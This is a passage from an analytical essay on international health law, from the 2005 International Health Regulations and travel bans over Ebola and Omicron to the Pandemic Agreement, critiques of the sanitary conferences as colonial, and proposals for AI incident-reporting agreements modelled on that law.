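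- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four screening questions is yes. It has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it. The fourth question is whether the event carries a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions, so a government may have to report an event partly because it expects other countries to impose them.

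This procedure still includes a shorter list of diseases. Le Moli found that many states wanted one during the negotiations. Governments must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and new types of human influenza. They must always apply the four questions to events involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, among others.

The WHO can also use reports from newspapers, laboratories and charities, and ask the government concerned to verify them. Its director-general can then consult a committee of experts and declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Directors-general had done this nine times by November 2026, including three times for Ebola. A declaration lets the WHO make recommendations, which countries are not obliged to follow.

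The limit on restrictions became much looser. A state can go beyond the WHO's advice if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would give the same protection. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider. The old fixed maximum suited three familiar diseases, but nobody could have set one in advance for a new virus. The looser limit also made it easier for a government with a weak case for closing its border to describe the closure as a precaution.

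The rules for suspect travellers improved on paper. Governments must respect travellers' dignity and human rights, provide food and water in quarantine, and generally cover the cost, unlike the officials at El Tor. People seeking to settle in a country have less protection, because the country can require a medical examination before admitting them and charge them for it.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

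Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and people are not infectious until they have symptoms. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, and the disease soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. The epidemic ended in 2016 after about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, nearly all in these three countries.

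On 8 August 2014 the WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency and advised against any general ban on travel or trade. It asked the affected countries to examine passengers before departure and to stop anyone with symptoms of Ebola from leaving. The 1894 convention had required similar departure controls for pilgrims.

Many governments did not follow the advice. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire closed their land borders that month, and British Airways and other airlines stopped flying to some of the affected countries. Australia suspended visas for people from the three countries in late October, and Canada did the same a few days later. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response reported in 2015 that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not called for. The restrictions added to the economic damage and made it harder for aid organisations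 to bring in staff and supplies.

The governments that imposed bans could point to a weakness in the WHO's approach. Thomas Eric Duncan left Liberia in September without symptoms and fell ill after reaching Dallas, so examination at the airport could not have stopped him. Two nurses who treated him caught Ebola, but it spread no further.

Nigeria had a more dangerous imported case in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Health workers traced almost 900 contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. This suggests that finding contacts quickly mattered more than keeping out every traveller, though a country with fewer trained staff might not have contained the outbreak.

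Some controls also applied to people who had gone to help. In October, New Jersey held Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from Sierra Leone, in a tent for about three days although she tested negative. The state wanted to protect the public, but the prospect of three weeks in quarantine on their return gave volunteers another reason to stay at home.

### Omicron, 2021

In November 2021, laboratories in Botswana and South Africa found a new variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. It had unusually many mutations, and cases around Johannesburg were rising quickly. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. The WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

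By then the United Kingdom had already stopped flights from South Africa, Botswana, Namibia, Zimbabwe, Lesotho and Eswatini, starting at noon on 26 November. From 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in those six countries, Malawi or Mozambique. The WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures against Omicron by 28 November, four days after South Africa's report.

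Omicron had already spread beyond southern Africa when South Africa reported it. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report, yet the Netherlands did not face comparable restrictions. Countries that had good laboratories and honestly published their results appeared to be the source of the variant, while infected countries that had not yet looked for it seemed safe.

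The American ban exempted citizens and permanent residents. Two passengers on the same plane from Johannesburg could have the same chance of infection, but only the American could enter the United States. Officials could require returning citizens to be tested, but the exemption depended on legal status.

Britain also required returning residents to spend ten nights in a quarantine hotel, at a charge of £2,285 for a single adult. The charge is hard to reconcile with the rule that states generally pay for quarantine themselves.

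Britain lifted its travel ban on 15 December because Omicron was already spreading there, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December. The bans may have delayed some infections by a few days, which can help if a government uses the time to vaccinate people. But the cancelled flights threatened the supply of chemicals that South African laboratories needed to study the variant. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for finding Omicron quickly.

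### Why reporting can cost more than silence

Governments still have the same commercial reason to delay reporting an outbreak as they did in the 1880s. Other countries may respond by closing their borders, and the reporting country bears most of the cost. Closing a border remains tempting because most of the people it keeps out cannot vote there, while a government that leaves it open and lets the disease in must answer to its own voters.

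Suppose a government finds ten cases of a new disease and expects restrictions to cost it $500 million if it reports them. If it waits two weeks instead, it thinks there is a one in three chance that the outbreak will die out unnoticed. Otherwise it will have to report a larger outbreak, at a total cost of $600 million. The expected cost of waiting is two-thirds of $600 million, or $400 million, which is $100 million less than the cost of reporting now. This calculation leaves out any harm the delay might do to other countries.

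In this example, reporting becomes the cheaper choice if the restrictions cost less than $200 million, which is the practical argument for limiting them. Compensating the reporting country could have the same effect. A higher chance that somebody else will reveal the outbreak could too, which is why the WHO's power to use unofficial reports matters. An outbreak is much harder to hide in a city full of mobile phones than it was in Hamburg in 1892.

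Real governments also have reasons to report outbreaks early. They may need foreign doctors and vaccines, or want to save lives. South Africa reported Omicron promptly even though it had seen what happened to other countries that did so. It also had scientists who could publish their findings independently, which many countries lack.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda showed that the problem remained. The outbreak involved the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. The WHO declared an emergency on 17 May. According to allAfrica (2026), Uganda had two confirmed cases by 22 May, both linked to Congo, and no known spread from either patient.

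For thirty days, the United States barred travellers who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, which is how long Ebola can take to appear. IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026) reports that the order first applied to non-citizens and later also to permanent residents. African governments imposed restrictions too. *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (Tasamba, 2026) notes that Uganda limited travel from Congo and that Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days.

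Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, warned in May that such restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that in June he asked governments to reconsider the restrictions on Uganda because the country was sharing information transparently.

In October the United States extended its travel notice on the three countries for another thirty days. Sekyi (2026), in *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*, reports that American officials acknowledged Uganda had contained its outbreak but feared new cases from Congo. They had some evidence for this, since a traveller had just gone from Congo to Uganda, flown to Nairobi and died there of Ebola. But the notice did not include Kenya, so it is hard to see a consistent rule in it.

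The WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, replied that travel restrictions had no scientific backing. His claim was too sweeping, because closing a border can delay the arrival of a disease, and several island states kept COVID-19 out for months. A better objection is that the restrictions did nothing for people in Congo, where most of the infections were. By 17 November, the WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths there.

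### Containment and prevention

Le Moli argues that the regulations have a "containment bias". They are designed to stop diseases from spreading between countries, but do little to prevent spillover, the passage of pathogens from animals to people. She considers spillover the main source of pandemic risk today. Preventing it might involve making livestock markets safer or reducing the destruction of forests where people come into contact with wild animals.

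She accepts that containment was a reasonable choice in 1851, when cholera and plague were already established in people and nobody understood how they had started. But containment was not the only choice even then. In 1894 Koch called the sanitary agreements "quite superfluous" because each country should stamp out cholera on its own territory.

Her evidence for the modern period comes from 76 documents on the 1995–2005 revision of the regulations. Governments disagreed over how to word the regulations' purpose, but their proposals all concerned the spread of disease. She concludes that governments were so used to thinking about borders that they never seriously considered preventing spillover, even though the WHO's own reports in those years warned of new diseases from animals.

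The documents are good evidence that spillover was missing from the negotiations, but weaker evidence of why. The WHO constitution allows binding regulations on quarantine and other procedures to prevent the international spread of disease. Drafters may have thought that farming and wildlife were outside this power, or that governments would refuse rules on them. Her criticism of the regulations still applies in either case, because the constitution took its idea of what health regulations were for from the old conventions.

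Kirchhelle and Podolsky find a similar weakness in how the law handles antibiotic resistance. Health officials designed the system to track one organism at a time as it crossed a border. But resistance can pass between different bacteria, many of them harmless, and it develops wherever people use antibiotics on patients or farm animals. Kirchhelle and Podolsky cite an estimate that resistance caused over 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Governments have adopted a global plan against it, but the plan is not binding.

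The duties that the regulations of 2005 created inside each country are the best counter-evidence. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* (Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues, 2025) lists eight "core capacities", including disease surveillance, laboratories, trained staff and health services able to treat patients in an emergency. The conventions of the 1890s did not oblige a government to provide such services for its own townspeople. If a district laboratory identifies Ebola in two days instead of two weeks, the patient's neighbours benefit before any foreign country does.

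Most of these capacities are used only after someone has fallen ill, so they do not answer Le Moli's point about spillover, but they do weaken the broader claim that the regulations protect only foreigners. The 2024 amendments went a little further by adding "prevent" to the list of required capacities. In the text published by the Council of the EU, countries must build the capacity to "prevent, detect, assess, notify and report events".

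Putting the duties into practice has been harder. States had five years to build the capacities, but by 2015, after several extensions, 127 of 196 countries still did not have them all. Each government reports on its own progress every year and can overstate it. Since 2016, foreign experts have also carried out joint evaluations, but only where the government invites them.

The WHO has also done much to control disease at its source outside the regulations. Its smallpox campaign vaccinated people in the countries where the disease was common, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign achieved far more than inspecting vaccination certificates at airports could have. The containment bias is therefore stronger in the WHO's binding rules than in its work as a whole. Governments have generally accepted legal duties to report disease and control it at borders, but have left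 clean water and vaccination to programmes that depend on donors.

### The amendments of 2024

COVID-19 led governments to reopen the regulations. The United States proposed amendments in January 2022, and states eventually submitted more than 300 proposals. The Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely and disrupting societies. In May 2026 the WHO decided that the Ebola epidemic did not meet this level. The amendments also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They set up a committee of states that helps with implementation but has no power to punish.

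On travel restrictions, governments agreed only that the director-general could help countries settle disputes. They did not restore a firm limit. The new rules would have given South Africa little more protection in 2021 than the old ones did.

The amendments gave poorer countries more in principle than in money. They make equity and solidarity guiding principles and ask the WHO to help countries obtain vaccines and medicines in an emergency. States' duties are subject to their own laws and available resources, so the text is weaker than Kamin-Friedman and colleagues suggest when they write that member states commit to providing funds for this.

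Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first, so their rejections may be temporary. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected on political grounds.

Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that the United States rejected the amendments. The health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the changes could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy and did not protect the WHO from political influence, particularly China's. Tedros replied that the WHO had no power to order lockdowns or similar measures. He was right about its legal powers, although a recommendation can still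 put political pressure on a government.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Unlike the regulations, it is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs sixty ratifications to take effect. The WHO's members thus returned to the method of the old sanitary conventions, and the agreement faces the same risk of a long delay.

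The agreement addresses some of the criticism about containment, with provisions for countries to reduce the risk of spillover and coordinate their work on human, animal and environmental health. Kamin-Friedman and colleagues describe a draft from April 2024 that also covered sanitation, routine vaccination and laboratory safety. The final text lets countries take their own means and circumstances into account, so a poor country could comply without doing much.

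The hardest part of the negotiations is pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Scientists need samples of a new virus and its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines, but the country that provides them may be unable to buy the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the WHO's laboratories in 2007 for this reason, after learning that a foreign company had used one of them to develop a vaccine. Other countries lost information that might have warned them of a pandemic, but Indonesia had few other ways to bargain.

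Under the agreement, countries would share samples and sequences quickly. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that free and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute them according to need.

This would give governments a reason to share what they find, which the earlier regulations mostly did not do. It would not fully solve the reporting problem, because the products would go to the countries that needed them most, which might not include the one that reported first. A country whose outbreak never became a pandemic emergency might suffer travel bans and receive nothing from this part of the system.

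The details belong in an annex, which the Assembly was supposed to consider in May 2026, but negotiators needed more time. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready.

Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September round. Delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, whether to leave out influenza, and which laboratories and databases could take part. They found some common ground but reached no consensus. These questions matter because a company that can download a sequence from a database outside the system may have no duty to share the vaccine it makes. After another round in November, governments aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member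 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Closer cooperation against pandemics still had broad political support. In October 2026 the United Nations General Assembly passed a declaration in favour of it by 153 votes to three. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained (allAfrica, 2026). A political declaration does not create legal duties, so voting for it committed governments to much less than agreeing to the annex would.

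### Who pays and who receives

The law has gradually recognised that poorer countries need help to carry out their duties, but most of the help remains voluntary.

| Rules | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations of 1951 and 1969 | Each state for its ports and airports; a reporting state through lost trade | Other states get a warning; shipping companies and airlines get limits on delays |
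| Regulations of 2005 | Each state for its own laboratories, staff and surveillance, with some voluntary aid | People in that state, and the countries an outbreak might reach |
| Amendments of 2024 | Existing donors, through a mechanism to coordinate their money; no new fund | Poorer states, if donors give more |
| Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | Countries supply samples and data; participating manufacturers supply products | Researchers and manufacturers get the samples; countries in need get products through the WHO |

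The World Bank tried to make payments more automatic in 2017 with a pandemic insurance scheme. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an epidemic met certain conditions. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country, however many people died in the first. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people there but very few in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing for it. Congo received money from a separate cash fund.

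The WHO depends on its members' contributions, and its largest contributor has left. President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had owed 22 per cent of members' compulsory contributions and had also given large voluntary sums. It left without paying about $260 million that the WHO considered due for 2024 and 2025.

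A country that leaves the WHO does not necessarily leave the regulations, since non-members such as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are also parties to them. Observador reports that the State Department thought the 2024 amendments would bind the United States, despite its withdrawal, unless it rejected them. During the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the United States could still use the warnings that Congo and Uganda sent through the WHO, though it no longer helped fund the organisation.

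## How far "colonial" describes the conferences

Le Moli is one of several writers who trace faults in present health law to the sanitary conferences. Many of them call the conferences colonial, but they mean different things by it, and some of these meanings are much easier to defend than others.

### Interpretations since 1950

Howard-Jones wrote in 1950 that governments had met to protect "certain favoured" nations, chiefly European ones, from infection by their less favoured neighbours in the East. Aginam's *The Nineteenth Century Colonial Fingerprints on Public Health Diplomacy* (2003) quotes this remark and a similar one, about the 1903 conference, from Howard-Jones's 1975 history. But that history is mostly about medicine, and Howard-Jones seems to have thought that better science would have brought better treaties sooner.

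Fidler's *The globalization of public health* emphasises globalisation instead, and treats the conferences as an early response to it. Railways and faster ships had created a risk that no government could control within its own borders, so governments turned to treaties, as they also did for narcotics, working conditions and polluted rivers. The conferences fit a wider pattern of international meetings. *Historical Dimensions of Global Health Governance*, by Berridge, Loughlin and Herring, cites a count of nearly 3,000 between 1815 and 1914, and some of these, such as a congress of eye doctors, can be explained without empire.

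But Fidler's survey also covers health treaties that were openly about ruling other people. In 1901 the United States Senate called for agreements to stop the sale of opium and alcohol to "aboriginal tribes and uncivilized races", and the American government proposed a treaty on alcohol the following year. The wording of an alcohol treaty shows how some of the governments that sent delegates to the sanitary conferences talked about non-Europeans when discussing health, though it is not evidence about a quarantine rule.

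Aginam, a law professor in Canada, argues that legal scholars have neglected whom the delegates wanted to keep out. He starts with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, when Europeans divided humanity into the civilised and the uncivilised, and argues that nineteenth-century international law made being civilised a condition of membership. The Ottoman Empire does not fit this account neatly, because it took part in the first conference five years before the European powers formally admitted it to their public law in 1856. In Aginam's view, the delegates built a "defence wall" around Europe, and its effects persist. In 1993, life expectancy was 43 years in one of the poorest countries and 78 in one of the richest.

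His remedy relies on reasoning close to what he criticizes in the conferences. He appeals to the "enlightened self-interest" of rich countries, arguing that they should fight disease abroad because it will eventually reach them. This gives them little reason to help with river blindness, one of the diseases he says they neglect, because it depends on a biting fly that lives near fast rivers in the tropics and so does not threaten cities such as Paris.

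Mark Harrison's *Disease, Diplomacy and International Commerce* (2006) examines the decades before 1851. Harrison agrees that commercial pressure did most to bring about quarantine reform, but he thinks diplomacy, not commerce, explains why most European governments came to want cooperation. As Berridge and colleagues summarise his argument, governments before 1815 used quarantine for purposes other than health, and relations between states changed after that date. The great powers that had defeated Napoleon wanted to preserve a balance among themselves, and a port that used quarantine to hurt a rival's trade could upset it. The quarrel between Malta and the Italian ports in the 1820s fits this account well. The account explains the origins of the conferences better than it explains what delegates did after 1865, when their attention moved to the pilgrimage.

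Huber, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, examines how travellers were sorted. The delegates wanted borders that were open and closed at once, so they let some people through and stopped others. She adds that British and French officials in the Red Sea connected pilgrims with pan-Islam, the movement to unite Muslims across state borders, and with resistance to colonial rule. Quarantine stations were convenient places to watch pilgrims, which gave officials a political reason to be strict that had nothing to do with cholera.

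The sociologist Alexandre White is more interested in habits of thought. The title of his book *Epidemic Orientalism* (2023) adapts the literary scholar Edward Said's term for a Western way of describing the East that helped the West to dominate it. White argues that a similar way of thinking about epidemics has lasted from 1851 to the present International Health Regulations and affects which outbreaks governments treat as urgent. Habits of thought are harder to document than rules, but the choice of diseases for the official list may provide evidence of them. The removal of typhus and relapsing fever from the list in 1969, which Le Moli attributes to rich countries' loss of interest, supports White's argument.

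Luis Aue's *Establishing the Health Governance of Flows* (2024) examines the Venice conference of 1892, where European governments would not let international experts tell them how to run their health services. The experts therefore limited themselves to movements of people, ships and information, which their governments could accept, and claimed this would work nearly as well. They also kept quiet about how deeply their rules intruded on colonised places. In an earlier talk at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Aue called the disinfecting barrier a "magic bullet" policy, which experts offered because a more modest proposal would not have got them a hearing.

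Aue's account plausibly explains why the conventions contain pages on disinfecting luggage and nothing on filtering a city's water, but he may date the change too late. According to an Edinburgh dissertation, *1851 International Sanitary Conference and the construction of an international sphere*, delegates were already trying to manage the flow of people at the first conference, forty-one years before the Venice conference.

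Sekalala (2025), in *Ending pandemics within the shadow of trade*, goes furthest in connecting the conferences to the present. She links the conventions of 1892 and 1893 to the travel bans against southern Africa in 2021. She also links colonial medicine, which looked after officials, settlers and soldiers first, to the patent rules that keep new medicines expensive. She concludes that global health law needs reparations, including changes that would let poorer countries make their own vaccines.

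Her argument is weak on the Dresden convention of 1893, which she describes as legal approval for keeping "infected" populations out. European governments wrote it after the epidemic in Hamburg, and most of its rules limited the restrictions they could impose on one another's travellers and goods.

### Three different claims

A writer who calls the conferences colonial may mean their aim, their methods or their legacy. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

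| Claim | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: the delegates wanted to protect Europe | They chose Europe's safety when it conflicted with the health of people elsewhere | They paid for measures that helped only people elsewhere, or accepted more risk to Europe for some other purpose |
| Means: the rules depended on imperial power | Strong states imposed controls on weak ones that they refused for themselves at similar risk | Strong states accepted the same controls, or weak ones chose them freely |
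| Legacy: the origin explains today's inequalities | An old feature survives, something has kept it in place, and it does harm now | The same inequality exists where the rules never applied, or later decisions explain it better |

### Whom the delegates wanted to protect

In a 1999 book that Aginam cites, Fidler observed that each cholera conference between 1866 and 1894 followed a new cholera scare in Europe. Cholera had also killed many pilgrims at Mecca in 1831, but no government proposed a conference then. The timing is only modest evidence of the governments' motives, since governments seldom act on a danger before it frightens them, and in 1831 they had no tradition of holding health conferences.

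Cases in which protecting Europe and protecting pilgrims required different measures help show how far the conferences were colonial. France's 1866 plan to close the Arabian ports would have put Europe's safety ahead of the pilgrims'. The 1894 rules for the journey home were also much stricter for pilgrims heading towards the Mediterranean than for those returning to India. India had as much reason as Egypt to fear a returning passenger with cholera, but the delegates were much more worried about the disease reaching Europe.

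The best argument against calling the conferences colonial is that the pilgrims themselves were dying. Perhaps 30,000 of them died in 1893, so even a conference with no interest in Europe would have had to deal with the pilgrimage. Inspection on the way to Mecca, clean drinking water on ships and limits on crowding could all save pilgrims' lives. Postcolonial critics can accept this and reply that pilgrims gained when their interests happened to match Europe's, and that delegates who put the pilgrims first would have spent more on Mecca's water and less on detaining people after they left. The reply is convincing, although Ottoman control of Mecca would have limited what foreign delegates could do there.

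Governments also weighed Europe's health against trade. Siddiqi, a writer on the WHO whom Aginam quotes, thought that for Britain and France the "fear of economic collapse overwhelmed their dread of imported disease". The canal rules of 1892, for example, left Italy and France at some risk for the sake of trade. Huber therefore describes the goal as stopping the spread of cholera while protecting trade and imperial traffic, which fits the evidence better than a goal of simply keeping disease out of Europe.

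The European governments also disagreed among themselves. Britain joined the Ottoman and Persian delegates in opposing the closure of the Arabian ports. When France claimed in the 1880s that ships were bringing cholera from British India, Britain threatened to divert its shipping from the French-run Suez Canal, according to Berridge and colleagues. In 1897 other governments severely criticised Britain over the plague in Bombay. Austria-Hungary had called for that year's conference because it feared that its Muslim subjects would bring plague home from Mecca. Most of them lived in Bosnia, so these pilgrims were among the Europeans the rules were meant to protect.

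With those qualifications, the claim about the aim is sound, but it is the least damaging of the three because all quarantine is meant to keep disease out. Genoa detained ships from Malta and the Ottoman authorities turned back ships on the Bosphorus for this reason. A government's decision to protect its own people first becomes colonial only when it makes others bear the burden without their consent.

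### Whose territory, and whose consent

India, Algeria and the Dutch East Indies were colonies, the Ottoman Empire and Persia were not, and Egypt fell somewhere in between. "Imperial" is a better word for the system as a whole, because it covers both direct foreign rule and the pressure that strong states put on weaker ones through arrangements such as the capitulations. "Colonial" is accurate for the controls on Indian and Javanese pilgrims, whose colonial governments negotiated for them.

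The main evidence that the conferences used imperial means is that European governments voted for controls in Ottoman territory comparable to those they refused at home. They would not accept a court of foreign consuls in 1851, American inspectors in their ports in 1881 or compulsory checks on their emigrants in 1894. Medical reasons alone cannot explain the difference, since emigrant ships could carry cholera as pilgrim ships did.

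Britain is a hard case if colonial health policy means that a ruling power shuts out the people it rules. For half a century it was the chief opponent of quarantine on traffic from India, and it resisted rules that would have stopped Indian pilgrims. A postcolonial historian would answer that Britain was defending ships, trade and political calm in India, and that it put much less effort into giving Indians clean water. The record supports this answer. In 1897, with other governments alarmed about plague, Britain suspended the pilgrimage for its Indian subjects altogether. So imperial power sometimes tightened the rules and sometimes loosened them, rather than simply producing stricter quarantine.

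Huber accepts that the Ottoman government wanted a quarantine service for its own reasons, but the government could not choose all the members of the council that ran it. The Ottomans were also an imperial power. Their Arab subjects in the Hejaz and Yemen had no delegates at the conferences either, and people on Kamaran might have seen little difference between rules made in Constantinople and rules made in Paris.

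Europeans also restricted one another. The Dresden convention let governments take special measures against gypsies, vagrants and emigrants, most of whom were European. Huber includes these groups because the officials who let warships and merchants pass without difficulty distrusted poor travellers wherever they came from. Including them strengthens her account of how officials sorted travellers, but it also means that colonialism explains less of the sorting, which depended partly on class, as did the definition of a pilgrim ship.

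Class does not fully explain the difference in treatment. The delegates required examinations of poor Muslims at departure, on the way and on the return journey, but not of poor Europeans leaving for America. The people of Hamburg also had a government that could bargain for them at Dresden, while Indians had only the British to speak for them. Of the three claims, the one about imperial means has the most specific evidence.

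### What an origin can and cannot prove

Aginam gives striking figures for the health gap between rich and poor countries, but they cannot show that the conferences caused it. The conventions did not cover malaria, sleeping sickness or river blindness, which he lists among the neglected diseases. *The globalization of public health* also points out that domestic sanitary reform did more than treaties to reduce deaths from infection in many Western countries. If so, the treaties contributed little to long life expectancy in rich countries, and they are unlikely to explain much of the rest of the gap.

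Colonial rule itself is a more promising explanation, because colonial governments decided where to lay water pipes and whom to treat. Aginam compares Florida with Haiti, where life expectancy was more than 19 years shorter. Haiti was a French colony until 1804, and from 1825 it had to pay France a ruinous indemnity for its independence. This history is a good reason to look for colonial causes of Haitian poverty, but those causes do not include inspection rules for the Suez Canal.

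Health in poor countries has also changed a great deal, while the history of the conferences has stayed the same. Kim, Novakovic and colleagues (2019), in *A critical assessment of the ideological underpinnings of current practice*, record large falls in child, maternal and malaria deaths between 2000 and 2015, though some groups gained much more than others. They nevertheless think that colonial medicine shaped present practice. Early doctors in the tropics were very successful at identifying germs, and international health programmes still tend to target a single germ with a drug or vaccine.

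The history Kim and colleagues tell includes a serious alternative, the Alma-Ata Declaration. In 1978, 134 countries signed it, calling for basic health care for everyone, with local communities helping to run it. The idea was popular among newly independent states, but it lost support during the Cold War and as governments turned to free-market policies in the 1980s. Critics also complained that nobody had worked out how to pay for it. Kim and colleagues would say that old assumptions made the narrower programmes look more scientific. They may be right, but the people who made the decisions of the 1980s had a choice, and an explanation that goes straight from 1851 to the present leaves them out.

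Judging something by its origin alone is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Rules can outlive their first purpose, as the duty to report outbreaks has. European governments wrote it into the Dresden convention to protect themselves from one another, and in 2026 Congo's reports gave Uganda warning of Ebola. A rule with an admirable origin can also become unfair. *A sociology of the colonial origins of governance and epidemic response*, a review of White's book, describes his method as genealogical, meaning that he traces how present arrangements grew out of past ones. This method can show that people chose an arrangement that now looks natural or purely technical, but it doesn't settle whether they should keep it.

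A critic who blames a present fault on the law's origins must show that the original feature survives and identify what has preserved it, such as a voting rule, a funding source or a drafting habit. The critic must also show that the feature now does more harm than a realistic alternative would, and consider simpler explanations, such as that rich countries ignore poor ones today because they can do so with little harm to themselves.

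Huber mentions a case in which these steps are easy to skip. In 2010, United Nations peacekeepers apparently brought cholera to Haiti after the earthquake there. This clearly resembles the nineteenth century, when governments exempted warships but detained pilgrims, but the resemblance does not prove that the earlier practice led to the later one. Somebody would have to show that the UN sent its troops without adequate health checks because of an inherited belief that soldiers are safe, and not because of haste or a wish to save money.

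Le Moli's argument about containment does better on this test, because the same narrow purpose appears in successive texts and the WHO constitution helps to explain why it survived. Her argument is weakest where it compares containment with an alternative, because nobody knows whether governments would have obeyed binding rules on farms and forests. The pilgrimage clauses fail the test at the first step because the Assembly deleted them in 1956, although their colonial origin is as clear as any.

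The Omicron travel bans are harder to judge. Sekalala points out that Britain imposed no similar ban on travellers from the United States, although cases there were high, which is good evidence of unequal treatment. But a former imperial power was evidently penalised for detecting a variant too. When Britain announced a new, faster-spreading variant in December 2020, more than forty countries stopped travellers from Britain within days, and France briefly closed the border even to lorries. This suggests that fear of a new variant explains part of the response to Omicron. It does not rule out unequal treatment, because the 2021 bans also covered neighbouring countries in southern Africa that had reported few or no cases of Omicron.

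Sekalala also notes that African governments closed their borders to one another during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, often to neighbours with no confirmed infections. She thinks they were repeating a colonial form of coercion in the hope of escaping travel bans and protecting their own trade. She may be right, and cabinet papers might confirm it. Without such evidence, the argument is too easy, because it treats closures by European and African governments alike as signs of colonial thinking, so no closure could count against it.

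The old treaties also limited travel restrictions more strictly than the rules in force in 2021, which makes it harder to trace the response to Omicron directly back to the 1890s. The Dresden convention would have kept the restrictions on South Africa short and local, so in this respect South Africa suffered from a departure from the nineteenth-century rules. A postcolonial critic could reply that European governments wrote those limits for countries like Germany and let them weaken once many of the countries reporting dangerous outbreaks were poor. Historians could test this against the records of the 1995–2005 negotiations.

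The strongest part of Sekalala's case concerns medicines, and it hardly depends on the conferences. The sanitary conventions had no rules on drug patents. Several African states set up pharmaceutical companies after independence, she writes, but many of these collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s, when international lenders were pressing governments to open their markets and reduce state support. International patent rules then made it harder to produce cheap copies of new drugs. She identifies the decisions, their dates and the people who made them. She also reports competing causes, including a lack of capital and dependence on imported machinery.

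Her call for reparations uses history differently. A claim for compensation can rest on a past wrong even if the rule behind it ended long ago, so an objection based on the genetic fallacy does not defeat it. The claimant still has to establish who suffered a loss and who should compensate them. A claim arising from the conferences could begin with the islanders of Kamaran, whose removal the 1894 convention demanded, if anyone can find out whether officials removed them and where they went.

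## What the history implies for AI agreements modelled on health law

Several writers want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that borrow from the International Health Regulations. Governments would report dangerous AI incidents to one another as they now report outbreaks, and in some versions an international body could declare an emergency. These proposals draw on the current regulations rather than the conferences that led to them. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison between the sanitary conferences and AI governance, so readers can't check the one here against an earlier version.

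The closest earlier work, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), drew most of its lessons from trade and environmental treaties. The sanitary conferences are worth adding because they left a long record of rules that some states wrote and other people had to follow. An AI agreement is not unfair merely because it resembles those rules, just as a current rule is not unfair merely because it dates from the 1890s, but the resemblance can suggest what to check.

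### Proposals that borrow from health law

The most detailed borrowing concerns when to report. Under the health regulations, governments must report even one case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI in eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would trigger an alert at once, even if nobody had yet been harmed: an AI system helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, the system's weights (the numbers that make it work) leave the company's control, or the developer loses control of the system itself.

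Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five called for an international response, two for sharing information, and three for no action. One of those three, a case of military targeting, was excluded because the framework follows existing rules that leave out military uses.

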